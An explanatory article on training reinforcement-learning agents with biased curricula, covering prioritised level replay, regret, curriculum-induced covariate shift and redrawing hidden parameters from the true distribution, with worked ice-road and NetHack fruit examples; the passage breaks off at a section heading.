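# Training on a biased curriculum while optimising for the true environment distribution: importance weighting and counterfactual transitions

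## Curricula, environment parameters and the true distribution

In machine learning, a curriculum is a procedure for choosing what a learner trains on, and in what order. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, the curriculum usually chooses the environments, such as which maze or stretch of road to use, or how much friction there is under the wheels. A good curriculum can speed up learning a great deal, but the learner sees some situations far more often in training than it will in use, and this can change the behaviour it learns.

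Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. Ice is rare and hard to spot in advance, and the car needs practice on it, so a sensible curriculum includes a lot of ice. But a car trained mostly on ice may drive as though ice were common, and go too slowly in fair weather. The aim is to choose the training episodes freely and still end with the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that is best under the true distribution, which is how often each environment occurs in the intended deployment.

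### Reinforcement learning in brief

In the standard setting, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length, an agent observes the state s of its environment and picks an action a. Its policy π gives each action a probability in each state. The environment then yields a reward r and moves to a new state s′. One such step is a transition, and a run of transitions from a starting state to a terminal one is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

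G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so reaching it sooner gives a slightly higher return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent keeps following its current policy. In most problems nobody can compute it exactly. A neural network estimates it instead, and the learning algorithm corrects the estimate with the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

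δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the network puts V(s) at 10. The agent acts, collects a reward of 1 and lands in a state worth 7, with γ = 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 6.3 − 10 = −2.7: the step went worse than predicted, and V(s) should come down. (This is the formula as Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, print it. Readers who look it up elsewhere will meet slips. The 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues has the two value terms swapped, and Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, drops the γ in one place.)

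The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus V(s). It measures how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour there, and if V is accurate, δ averages out to exactly this quantity. Policy-gradient methods use it directly. They move the weights φ of the policy network in the direction

E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

which makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less so. In practice the estimate of A is a discounted sum of the TD errors over the rest of the episode, Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ δₜ₊ₖ, where λ trades bias against variance. The curriculum experiments below all use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch of data can move the policy.

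What the agent learns from a step therefore depends on the reward and the next state. Training on fictitious transitions, one remedy for a biased curriculum, replaces exactly these two quantities.

### Acting on a history

Agents rarely see the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an environment where the agent receives only an observation, which may be noisy or incomplete. Murphy gives the example of a robot whose camera shows a door. The same image could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. The agent has to use its memory, so its policy depends on the history τ, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode.

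In principle, the agent can compress the history into a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible current states that it updates with Bayes' rule after every observation. The belief state contains everything an optimal policy needs from the past. Murphy calls computing it exactly "wildly intractable", and practitioners commonly feed the observations to a recurrent neural network that learns what to remember during training.

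Two drivers on a road that may be icy can see the same grey tarmac ahead, but only the one who has slid twice in the last kilometre has reason to slow down. How much those slides should matter depends on how common ice is, which an ordinary learner can estimate only from its training episodes. A curriculum changes how often ice appears in those episodes. Jiang and colleagues call the resulting mismatch with the true distribution curriculum-induced covariate shift.

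### Environments with free parameters

A POMDP describes one environment, while a curriculum needs a whole family to choose from. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, supplied the formal device, the underspecified POMDP:

⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

Here A, O and S are the sets of actions, observations and states, I is the function that turns states into observations, and R is the reward function. The added element is Θ, the set of possible environment parameters. The transition function T takes a particular setting θ as an input, so the next state depends on the current state, the action and θ. In a maze, θ might hold the positions of the walls. On the icy road, it holds the shape of the track and the location of every patch of ice.

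Dennis and colleagues let θ vary from one time step to the next. For present purposes it stays fixed through an episode, and an environment with its parameters fixed is a level. The agent does not observe θ, though its history may reveal parts of it. (The related term "contextual MDP" is a trap: Jiang applies it to the case where the agent does see θ, and Murphy to the case where it does not.)

Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. Two distributions over levels now matter. The true distribution P̄ gives the frequencies in deployment, and the curriculum distribution P gives the frequencies in training, which may shift as the agent improves. The designer wants the policy that maximises

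Σ P̄(θ) V(π, θ)

but a learning algorithm that simply trains on whatever levels the curriculum supplies will push up

Σ P(θ) V(π, θ).

### Why anyone biases training

Domain randomisation draws every training level from a fixed distribution, which is uniform in Dennis and colleagues' work. In the experiments most relevant here, the fixed distribution is P̄ itself, so there is no mismatch and the learner optimises the right objective from the start without correction.

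Training on the true distribution gives a learner little experience of rare events. In the driving experiments of Jiang and colleagues, each track has its own ice rate q, the probability that any given tile is icy, and q follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution. The average rate is one tile in sixteen. The share of tracks with a rate above x is (1 − x)¹⁵, which is about 1 in 28 for rates above 0.2 and about 1 in 2,100 for rates above 0.4. A learner that drove ten thousand tracks would meet roughly five with rates above 0.4. Five episodes give a very noisy gradient, and because such tracks are so rare, driving them well barely raises the average return.

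Another problem is that hard tasks give no reward at first. The same paper has a game in which the agent must cross up to eight rooms, kicking down the locked doors between them, and then eat the right one of two fruits. It is rewarded only at the end, and only if it finishes within 250 steps. An untrained agent acting more or less at random will almost never get through eight rooms, so nearly every return is zero and the agent has almost nothing to learn from. In a level with one or two rooms, it sometimes succeeds by luck and can learn from those successes.

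Which levels teach an agent the most depends on what it can already do. In the original work on level replay, Jiang and colleagues argue that temporal-difference (TD) errors can identify these levels. When a level is far too hard, every attempt fails, the value network correctly predicts failure, and the errors are small. They are also small once the agent has mastered the level. In between, the outcome changes as the agent learns, so the predictions are often wrong and the errors are larger. Sampling levels by the size of these errors, with no outside measure of difficulty, significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 procedurally generated games in the Procgen benchmark.

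Domain randomisation is a reasonable baseline in some environments. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found it moderately successful at car racing, where the agent receives rewards constantly and random tracks sometimes contain hairpin bends. It did much worse in mazes, where the only reward is for reaching the goal.

### Regret

Later curriculum methods rank levels by regret, the gap between the return of the best policy on a level and the return of the current policy:

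Regret(π, θ) = max over π* of V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

A minimax-regret policy minimises its largest regret over all levels. Jiang illustrates this with an ice-cream vendor who must place an order before knowing the weather. The entries are profits in dollars, and the average treats the three kinds of weather as equally likely.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
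| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 200 |

On a hot day the large order earns 750 and the small one 150, so the small order's regret is 600. The large order has the smallest worst-case regret, but the medium order earns more on average. The regrets don't depend on how likely each kind of day is. If only one day in ten were hot, and the rest were split equally between cold and warm, the large order would average 255 and the medium order 365, but the large order would still be the minimax-regret choice. So a minimax-regret policy need not be the best policy under P̄, or even close to it.

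Curriculum designers also like regret because it does not favour impossible levels, such as mazes with a walled-off goal. A curriculum that selects levels for the agent's lowest return will end up with these levels, but their regret is zero because even the best policy fails there. Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap in reward between success and failure is wider than the range of rewards within either outcome. If the apple is the right fruit in some levels and the banana in others, and nothing in the agent's history shows which, no single policy succeeds in all of them and the theorem does not apply.

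### Robust prioritised level replay

Robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥), from the 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues, is the curriculum method that appears most often in work on this subject. It keeps a buffer of at most K levels and repeats the following steps.

1. Toss a biased coin. With probability p, the next episode replays a level from the buffer. Otherwise a generator supplies a new level at random.
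2. On a new level, the agent plays one episode purely for evaluation. The algorithm computes a score for the level and leaves the policy alone.
3. On a replayed level, the agent plays an episode, PPO updates the policy from it, and the algorithm refreshes the level's score.
4. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the algorithm finds the level with the lowest replay probability and swaps it for the new one, but only if the new one has the higher score.

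The score stands in for regret, which nobody can compute without already having the best policy for the level. One estimator averages the positive part of the advantage estimates over the episode:

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

Jiang and colleagues call this score highly biased because it depends on what the current policy achieves. Their alternative subtracts the value network's prediction from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. Neither score equals the true regret. For example, both are near zero on a solvable level where the agent has always failed and the value network predicts failure.

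The replay probability mixes score with age:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) P_S + ρ P_C

P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1 and the temperature β controls how concentrated P_S is on the top ranks. P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the level's last visit. P_C is included because scores become outdated. For example, a level that was hard ten thousand episodes ago may be easy now.

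Jiang reports settings of β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3 for the original version of the method. In a buffer of three levels, ranked 1, 2 and 3 and last visited 10, 40 and 50 episodes ago, a β this low gives the top-ranked level 99.9% of P_S. The age term shifts some probability to the other two levels, so the replay probabilities are about 73%, 12% and 15%. The lowest-scoring level gets more visits than the middle one because it has waited longer.

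Step 2 looks wasteful, and the original method did train on new levels. The case against doing so comes from treating the curriculum as a game between the agent and whatever picks its levels. Suppose a regret-maximising teacher picks a fraction p of the training levels and chance picks the rest. At a Nash equilibrium, a point where no player gains by changing strategy alone, Jiang and colleagues show that the agent's worst-case regret is within

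2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the best achievable, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. At p = 0.5 that allowance equals the entire range of returns, so the bound promises nothing. Skipping the updates on random levels removes the allowance altogether. The guarantee still holds only at equilibrium, and the paper offers no proof that training gets there.

In the version that Jiang and colleagues describe in 2022, new levels come from the true distribution, P̄. PLR⊥ therefore discards the only episodes with the right frequencies and trains entirely on the selected ones.

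PLR⊥ still works well, at least for making agents robust. In the mazes, it beat both domain randomisation and the original method after an equal number of gradient updates. On 20 tracks copied from Formula 1 circuits, it beat the original method with half as many updates. But these tests measured transfer to mazes and tracks unlike the training ones, with no stated P̄ to weight them by. An agent could do very well on them and still be too cautious or too bold for the roads it will actually drive.

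## When a biased training distribution changes the best policy

An agent that trains on icy roads too often may still learn the policy it would have learned from an unbiased sample of roads, or it may learn the opposite one. A road with a single decision is enough to show both outcomes.

### The ice road

A car reaches a stretch of road and can take it fast or slowly. Driving fast earns 10 if the road is dry and −100 if it is icy. Driving slowly earns 6 either way. The ice is invisible. If it occurs with probability p, driving fast is worth

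10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

on average, which is more than 6 as long as p is below 4/110, or about 3.6%.

Suppose that 2% of roads are icy in deployment. Driving fast is then worth 7.8 per trip and is the best policy. If a curriculum raises the share of icy roads to 50% in training, driving fast is worth −45 there, so any competent learner will settle on driving slowly. In deployment, it will then earn 6 per trip instead of 7.8. Longer training or a bigger network won't help, because driving slowly is the best policy for the training roads.

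The bias changes the best policy only if it moves the ice rate across the threshold. Raising the rate from 2% to 3.5% doesn't change the best policy, and neither does raising it from 10% to 50%, since driving slowly is best at both of those rates. A biased curriculum can also make the learner drive too fast. If 10% of real roads were icy and the curriculum showed ice on only 1%, the learner would drive fast and earn −1 per trip instead of the 6 it could earn by driving slowly.

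### The value of a policy at a history

Jiang and colleagues call a curriculum-induced covariate shift problematic if, at some history τ, the best policy for the curriculum distribution differs from the best policy for the true one:

argmax V(π | τ) ≠ argmax V̄(π | τ)

Here V(π | τ) is the expected return from τ onwards when levels come from the curriculum distribution P, and V̄(π | τ) is the same quantity when they come from the true distribution P̄. Because P shifts during training, the definition uses P at the equilibrium of the game between agent and teacher.

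To see when the two can differ, split the value by level. Let Ṽ(π | τ, θ) be the expected return from τ onwards on level θ. It does not depend on how common θ is. Then

V̄(π | τ) = Σ P̄(θ | τ) Ṽ(π | τ, θ)

where the sum runs over all levels and Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P̄(θ | τ) = P̄(θ) L(τ | θ) / Σ P̄(θ′) L(τ | θ′)

L(τ | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the history τ on level θ. It includes the probabilities of the agent's own past actions, but the agent chose those from what it had observed, so they are the same for every θ and cancel. The denominator is the same for every policy. The ranking of policies at τ therefore depends on a sum of three-part products:

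prior × likelihood × value given θ

Replacing P̄ by P changes only the prior.

For any two levels, the odds after a history are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. On the ice road, the true prior odds of ice are 1 to 49, but the curriculum makes them 1 to 1. So after any history, a learner that has adapted to the curriculum acts as though the odds of ice were 49 times their true value. Evidence never removes this factor, but it can push the probability of ice so close to 0 or 1 that the factor doesn't change the decision.

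In the extreme case, a history τ rules out every level except one, θ*. The likelihood is then zero for all the others, so only the θ* term of the sum remains, and after normalisation the value is Ṽ(π | τ, θ*) whatever the prior was. This argument requires P and P̄ to share support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same levels. If P(θ*) is zero, the learner never trains on θ*. Levels that appear only in the curriculum can also cause problems. If the curriculum includes oil spills that feel just like ice, and real roads have none, a skid that would be enough to identify ice in deployment could come from either ice or oil in training.

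The 2022 paper sets the likelihood at θ* to 1, which is imprecise, because a particular sequence of skids may have a probability of one in a thousand even on the road where it happened. The argument needs the likelihood to be zero for every other level. Jiang corrects the wording in his thesis, where the likelihood is positive at θ* and zero elsewhere, and the unnormalised sum is a constant multiple of the value at θ*. The constant is the same for all policies, so it cannot change which one is best.

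With shared support, a biased curriculum can therefore change the best policy at τ only through hidden parameters, the ones that τ does not determine. Jiang and colleagues call these parameters aleatoric and at first describe them as holding uncertainty that would remain even with infinite data. The derivation requires only that they be undetermined at τ. For example, a patch of ice may be hidden from the top of a hill and obvious at the bottom, but the agent has to decide at the top how fast to start down. The paper later widens the term to include uncertainty that would merely take substantial resources to reduce.

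### Five versions of the road

When the ice is visible, the best policy is to drive slowly on ice and fast on dry roads. It earns an average of 9.92 per trip with ice at 2% and 8 with ice at 50%. The same policy is best in both cases, so the curriculum can include any amount of ice.

Next, suppose that the ice is invisible but the car can test for it, by creeping along for a few metres to see whether the wheels skid. The test costs 1, and the car then chooses its speed. If the test is perfect, this plan is worth

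10(1 − p) + 6p − 1 = 9 − 4p

which is 8.92 with ice at 2% and 7 with ice at 50%. Both times it beats committing to a speed at the start, so the biased curriculum does no harm. It would do harm if ice were rarer. Below an ice rate of about 0.94% the best plan is to set off fast without testing, and a learner trained at 50% would keep paying for a test that isn't worth its price. The skid reveals everything about the ice, but the car has to decide whether to test before it has that information.

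Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the wheels skid on 90% of icy roads and 5% of dry ones, and the car always takes the test. If 2% of roads are icy in deployment and 50% in training, Bayes' rule gives the following:

| Result of the test | Chance of ice in deployment | Chance of ice in training | Best speed in deployment | Best speed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skid | 27% | 95% | Slow | Slow |
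| No skid | 0.2% | 9.5% | Fast | Slow |

The curriculum greatly inflates the chance of ice after a skid, but this doesn't change the best action. The bias does change the best action after a clean test, which happens on 93% of real trips. If the wheels skidded on 99% of icy roads instead of 90%, the chance of ice in training after a clean test would fall to about 1%. That is below the 3.6% threshold, so the learner would go back to driving fast. The history therefore doesn't have to determine the parameter completely, as long as it leaves the training and real probabilities of ice on the same side of the threshold.

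When the ice stays hidden, nothing in the learner's history changes the probability of ice. This is the case in the original example, where the learner drives slowly on every trip when it should have driven fast.

A curriculum that never samples ice causes a different kind of failure. If the ice is invisible, the learner drives fast, which is right when 2% of real roads are icy but returns 7 less per trip than driving slowly when 10% are. Making the ice visible doesn't reliably prevent the failure, because the learner has no experience of driving on it. Driving fast and driving slowly on ice are equally good under P, where ice never occurs, so the learner's behaviour on ice depends on how its network extrapolates from dry roads. If it drives fast on ice, the expected return falls from 9.92 to 7.8 when 2% of real roads are icy.

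Few curricula literally meet the shared-support condition at any given moment. In the driving experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the level buffer held 500 tracks, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of track and ice pattern, so the learner must generalise from the tracks it sees to others like them. The condition is best read as a warning against leaving out a whole kind of situation.

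In the last version, the ice is visible but the policy is too limited to respond to it. Suppose the car must drive at one fixed speed on all roads. Driving fast is then worth 7.8 in deployment and −45 in training, the same as if the ice were invisible, and the curriculum again produces a car that always drives slowly. A real network is less limited, but it shares weights between situations, so an adjustment that improves cornering on ice can make cornering on dry roads slightly worse. When the network cannot do both well, how often each condition appears in training determines which one it handles worse.

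Jiang and colleagues (2022) write that curriculum-induced covariate shift does not occur in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the curriculum determines the goals, because the agent observes its goal. That follows if the policy can respond to each goal separately, but a policy with limited capacity may not be able to. For example, a robot arm whose network is too small to reach every target accurately may become precise on the targets it trained on most and inaccurate on the ones its owner cares about.

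### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians studied a version of this problem, called covariate shift, long before it was studied in curricula. The inputs x have different distributions in training and in use, but the distribution of the output y for a given x stays the same. For example, a hospital might fit a model to mostly elderly patients and then use it on the general population. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between x and y.

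If some parameters match the true conditional distribution, a shift in the input distribution does not change the best parameters. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3*. For each input x, no parameters achieve a higher expected log-likelihood than the true ones, because the shortfall is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The average shortfall is therefore never negative either, whatever the distribution of x, so the true parameters are optimal for every input distribution.

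A misspecified model cannot match the true function everywhere, so fitting it means trading error at some inputs against error at others. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fitting a straight line to a quadratic function. Suppose y = x², x takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and we fit the line by least squares.

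| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Frequency in training | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Frequency in use | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Best line for training | −0.95 | 1.42 | 3.79 |
| Best line for use | −0.21 | 1.42 | 3.05 |

Under the true environment's frequencies, the line fitted to the training frequencies has a mean squared error of 0.49, whereas the best possible line has 0.19. More data from the training distribution would not close this gap. A quadratic would fit all three points exactly under either set of frequencies.

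The classic paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), shows that when the model is misspecified and data is plentiful, it is best to weight each observation by the density of its x in the target population divided by its density in the sample. When the model is correct, uniform weights are best. With moderate amounts of data, the best choice lies somewhere between. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large set of well-specified problems, unweighted maximum likelihood needs less data than the weighted version. However, weighting is optimal under certain worst-case forms of misspecification.

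Flexibility alone does not guarantee that a model class is well specified, so we can't assume that large neural networks are. Gogolashvili and colleagues show this for kernel ridge regression, a method whose models range from straight lines to very flexible curves. If the true function lies outside the class, for example because it has a jump and every function in the class is smooth, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which generally differs from the best one for the test inputs. Extra capacity reduces the problem because the best approximations are then closer to the truth and to each other.

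Whether the ice road is a covariate shift depends on what counts as an input. If the input includes the ice, it is a standard covariate shift, because a fast car on ice earns −100 in both training and deployment, and only the frequency of ice differs. If the input is only what the agent can see, the relation between input and outcome has also changed, because fast driving on the same grey tarmac ends badly half the time in training and one time in fifty in deployment. Under the first description, a policy that cannot see ice is a misspecified model, since it cannot drive slowly on ice and fast everywhere else. Hidden parameters and limited capacity therefore cause the same problem, because both force a single choice to serve several situations, and the training frequencies determine the compromise. A larger network may overcome limited capacity by learning to use visible ice, but it cannot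 overcome a hidden parameter that leaves no trace in its observations.

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study how bad the compromise can get. They assume that the class contains a good predictor, one within ε of the truth at every input, and that no input is more than C times as common in the test distribution as in training. Even with infinite data, ordinary least squares can then pick a predictor whose squared test error is as high as Cε², although the good predictor's is at most ε².

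Their construction uses two predictors. For example, when ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the test inputs all come from a region that makes up 1% of the training data. The first predictor is off by 0.05 everywhere. The second is exact outside that region and off by just under 0.5 inside it. The first has a mean squared training error of 0.0025, and the second's is slightly lower, so least squares chooses the second. Its test error is almost 0.25, nearly a hundred times that of the first.

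The factor C grows when training under-samples something common in deployment, but over-sampling something rare need not make it large. Raising the share of icy roads from 2% to 50% cuts dry roads from 98% to 50%, so C is only 1.96. If a curriculum drew half of its training levels from the true distribution, C could never exceed 2. PLR⊥ trains only on replayed levels, so it has no such safeguard. Even a small C does not guarantee a good policy, because the bound assumes a class with a predictor that is good everywhere. When the ice is hidden, no policy is good on both kinds of road, and a C of 1.96 is enough to reverse the decision.

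Amortila and colleagues also show how to avoid the amplification without knowing the test distribution. Their disagreement-based regression compares each pair of candidate predictors only on inputs where the two differ by more than a set tolerance. In the example above, the flawed predictor's many tiny gains elsewhere no longer offset its large errors in one region. With enough data, the test error is of order ε², with no factor of C. They use the method to fit value functions in reinforcement learning, where such errors would otherwise affect the choice of policy. The method addresses the problem of limited models, but not that of hidden parameters.

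### Three objectives

So far "best" has mostly meant the highest expected return in deployment, which Jiang and colleagues write as Ū(π). They optimise something slightly different. Let D be the distribution of histories in training, and let Ū(π | τ) be the expected return after history τ, with the hidden parameters at their true probabilities given τ. Their objective is

Ū_D(π) = E over τ from D of Ū(π | τ).

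The curriculum still determines how often each history occurs, but its frequencies no longer affect the estimated value of an action after that history. The remaining objective is to minimise worst-case regret.

Suppose a frost warning sign on the ice road lights up on 10% of real trips. The road is icy on 11% of trips when the sign is lit and 1% when it is dark, or 2% overall. Driving fast is worth −2.1 on average when the sign is lit, so the car should slow down, and 8.9 when it is dark, so the car should drive fast. Now suppose a curriculum makes half of the training roads icy, while the sign still lights up at the same rates on icy and dry roads as before. The sign is then lit on 32% of training trips, and a third of the roads with a dark sign are icy.

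| Policy | Expected return, Ū | True utility over training histories, Ū_D | Plain average return in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 8.6 | 8.0 | −16.0 | 47.7 |
| Always fast | 7.8 | 5.4 | −45.0 | 106 |
| Always slow | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4 |

Following the sign is the best policy under both Ū and Ū_D, but a learner that maximises its average return in training ignores the sign and always drives slowly.

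Ū and Ū_D agree because the policy can respond to each history separately. In Ū_D, each history contributes its true utility multiplied by its frequency in training. Changing the frequencies changes how much each history counts, but the policy can still do the best thing after a lit sign and the best thing after a dark one, without trading one off against the other. Tian's proof uses the same step, with inputs instead of histories.

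In longer episodes, the utility after an early history depends on what the agent does later, but the best choices after different histories still do not conflict. One can work backwards from the end of the episode, choosing the best action after each of the longest histories, then after the histories one step shorter, and so on. This gives a single policy that is best after every history, so it maximises Ū_D for any D.

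Jiang and colleagues claim only that the policy that maximises Ū_D is optimal for the true distribution on the support of D, that is, after histories that occur in training. Even when the training and true distributions share support over levels, training may not include every history that matters, because histories also depend on what the agent does. For example, a learner that stops driving fast early in training may never again see what happens halfway round a bend at speed, however many such roads the curriculum supplies.

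Ū and Ū_D can have different best policies when the network's capacity is too limited. Suppose once more that the car must have a single speed, whatever the sign shows. Under Ū it should always drive fast, for 7.8 against 6. Under Ū_D it should always drive slowly, for 6 against 5.4. Both calculations use the correct probabilities of ice, but the curriculum makes lit signs more common, and a policy with one speed has to average over lit and unlit signs. In this example the preference flips once the sign is lit on more than about 26% of training trips. So a method that gets the hidden parameters exactly right can still produce the wrong policy if the network is too limited, and correcting that would also require accounting for how often each history occurs.

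Worst-case regret has a different optimum even for an unlimited policy, as it did for the ice-cream vendor. In the table it favours driving slowly, because a car that follows the sign drives fast on the 45% of icy roads where the sign is dark, with a regret of 106 each time.

Suppose there is no sign, a regret-maximising teacher shows ice with probability p, and the agent drives fast with probability x. The agent's expected regret is 106x on an icy road and 4(1 − x) on a dry one, and these are equal when x is 3.6%. Driving fast and driving slowly earn the same expected reward when p is also 3.6%. At equilibrium, the curriculum is therefore exactly at the threshold where the best policy changes, so training on it does not favour driving fast, which is the best policy for deployment. Before reaching equilibrium, the teacher and agent may cycle, with ice on the roads whenever the agent speeds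 up and dry roads whenever it slows down, much as Jiang and colleagues saw in their fruit-choice game. If training does reach the equilibrium, the agent drives fast on about one trip in 28 and earns 6.07 per trip on real roads, where always driving fast would have earned 7.8.

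## Drawing hidden parameters from the true distribution

A biased curriculum does most of its harm through the parameters that the learner can't see, so the obvious fix is to stop the curriculum from choosing them. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. The curriculum still picks the rest of each level, such as the layout and the difficulty, but the simulator redraws the hidden parameters from the true distribution P̄ before every episode. In the ice road example, the curriculum could include any number of hairpin bends, but 2% of the roads would be icy.

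### Why redrawing removes the bias

Write m for the part of a level that the curriculum controls (the map of the road, say) and h for the hidden part (the ice). Under naive grounding, a training level has probability

P(m) P̄(h | m)

while its true probability is P̄(m) P̄(h | m). Suppose the history τ reveals m. Then only levels with that m contribute to the sum of prior × likelihood × value, and for all of them the training prior is the true prior multiplied by the same constant, P(m)/P̄(m). The constant cannot change which policy is best at τ.

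The argument fails if the history doesn't fully determine m, because the undetermined part is then also a hidden parameter, and the curriculum still biases it. The argument also requires drawing h from the conditional distribution P̄(h | m) rather than at its overall frequency. Suppose, using the figures from the frost-sign example, that a tenth of trips cross mountains, and that roads are icy on 11% of those trips and 1% of the others. A car trained in a simulator that redraws ice at the overall rate of 2% will learn to drive fast in the mountains, where driving slowly is better.

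A method with a level buffer, such as PLR⊥, has to redraw the hidden parameters at every replay. If the buffer stored the ice along with the map, high-scoring combinations would stay in it and the bias would return. Redrawing makes the score noisier, since a map may look hard on one visit only because it happened to be icy.

Jiang and colleagues write that under naive grounding the training histories follow their true distribution, so the objective Ū_D becomes Ū. This is strictly true only if the maps also appear at their true frequencies, though a mismatch in those frequencies matters mainly when the network's capacity is limited.

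### Stochastic Fruit Choice

The clearest test is Stochastic Fruit Choice, the fruit game mentioned earlier, which Jiang and colleagues built on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent must cross up to eight rooms to reach an apple and a banana, and nothing in its observations shows which is the right one to eat. A correct choice earns 3 for the apple or 10 for the banana, and a wrong choice earns nothing. Eating either fruit ends the episode.

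Reaching the fruit is difficult. The agent observes a 21 by 79 grid of symbols and has ten actions: eight directions of movement, kicking and eating. A locked door may take several kicks to open, and kicking a wall by mistake reduces health, so an agent that does it too often can die before it reaches the last room.

The apple is the right fruit in 70% of levels. An agent that finishes every level earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average by always choosing the apple, and 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 by always choosing the banana. The best policy is therefore to choose the banana every time, even though it is usually the wrong fruit.

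Jiang and colleagues compared domain randomisation, plain PLR⊥ and PLR⊥ with naive grounding, using ten runs of 200 million steps for each method. Domain randomisation levelled off at a mean return of about 1.0. Its fruit frequencies were correct, but its levels were often too long for an untrained agent. An agent that finishes a level gets 3.0 on average if it eats bananas and 2.1 if it eats apples, so a return of 1.0 means that the agent was finishing between a third and a half of its levels.

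Plain PLR⊥ did worst. Its curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually right. Once an agent has settled on bananas, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so PLR⊥ favours apple levels until the agent switches. The regret is then 10 on banana levels, and the curriculum swings back. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that a deep reinforcement learner's data already changes whenever its policy does, which is a source of instability, and that adaptive curricula add another by changing the distribution of levels. Choosing the wrong fruit cannot fully explain PLR⊥'s result, because an agent that finished every level and always ate the apple would still earn 2.1. The swings must also have kept the agent from learning to get through the rooms.

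With naive grounding, the apple was the correct fruit in 70% of levels throughout training, and the curriculum controlled only the rooms. The number of rooms rose as the agent improved. At test time, the agent solved levels with more rooms than the other two agents could, and it ate the banana in every level it solved. Plain PLR⊥ and grounded PLR⊥ differ only in whether the curriculum or the true distribution determines the correct fruit, so comparing them isolates the effect of the hidden parameter.

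The two fruits are equally good when the apple is right with probability 10/13, or about 77%. Jiang and colleagues also tried frequencies of 0.5 and 0.3 and found that the damage to plain PLR⊥ shrank as the true frequency moved away from 10/13.

| True chance that the apple is right | Always apple | Always banana | Rise in that chance needed to make apples the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7 points |
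| 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 | 27 points |
| 30% | 0.9 | 7.0 | 47 points |

When the apple is right 70% of the time, a small excess of apple levels is enough to reverse the best choice, so the curriculum can reverse it repeatedly. But a wrong preference loses only 0.9 expected reward per solved level, compared with 6.1 when the apple is right 30% of the time. At exactly 10/13, it would lose nothing. Any damage near that point therefore comes from disrupted learning rather than the agent's final choice. Three frequencies, all on the same side of the threshold, are weak evidence for a general pattern.

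Domain randomisation also does poorly outside this game. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen curricula. For each robot and set of test levels, they formed a top group of the best method and any that were not significantly worse. Uniform sampling over the full range of terrain appeared in none of the 20 top groups. On the Unitree Go1 robot, it solved 35% of random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, while a control trained only on easy terrain solved 62%. It was also significantly worse than the best method on new levels at full difficulty, the distribution it had trained on. The policies in this benchmark cannot see the terrain, so a curriculum with an easy start biases a hidden parameter, but the extra learning outweighed any harm from this bias.

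### What naive grounding gives up

The fruit game suits naive grounding because the hidden fruit affects nothing until the agent eats. An agent gains no skill from seeing more banana levels, so removing the curriculum's control over the fruit does not harm training.

Ice is different because a car that skids has to recover, and recovering takes practice. A curriculum would normally add more ice when an agent handles it badly, but naive grounding keeps ice as rare as it is under domain randomisation. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that control over hidden parameters is valuable when they affect the episode before its last step. In their icy driving experiments, naive grounding did well on average but worse on very icy tracks than a method that let the curriculum control the ice.

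### Ending the curriculum at the target

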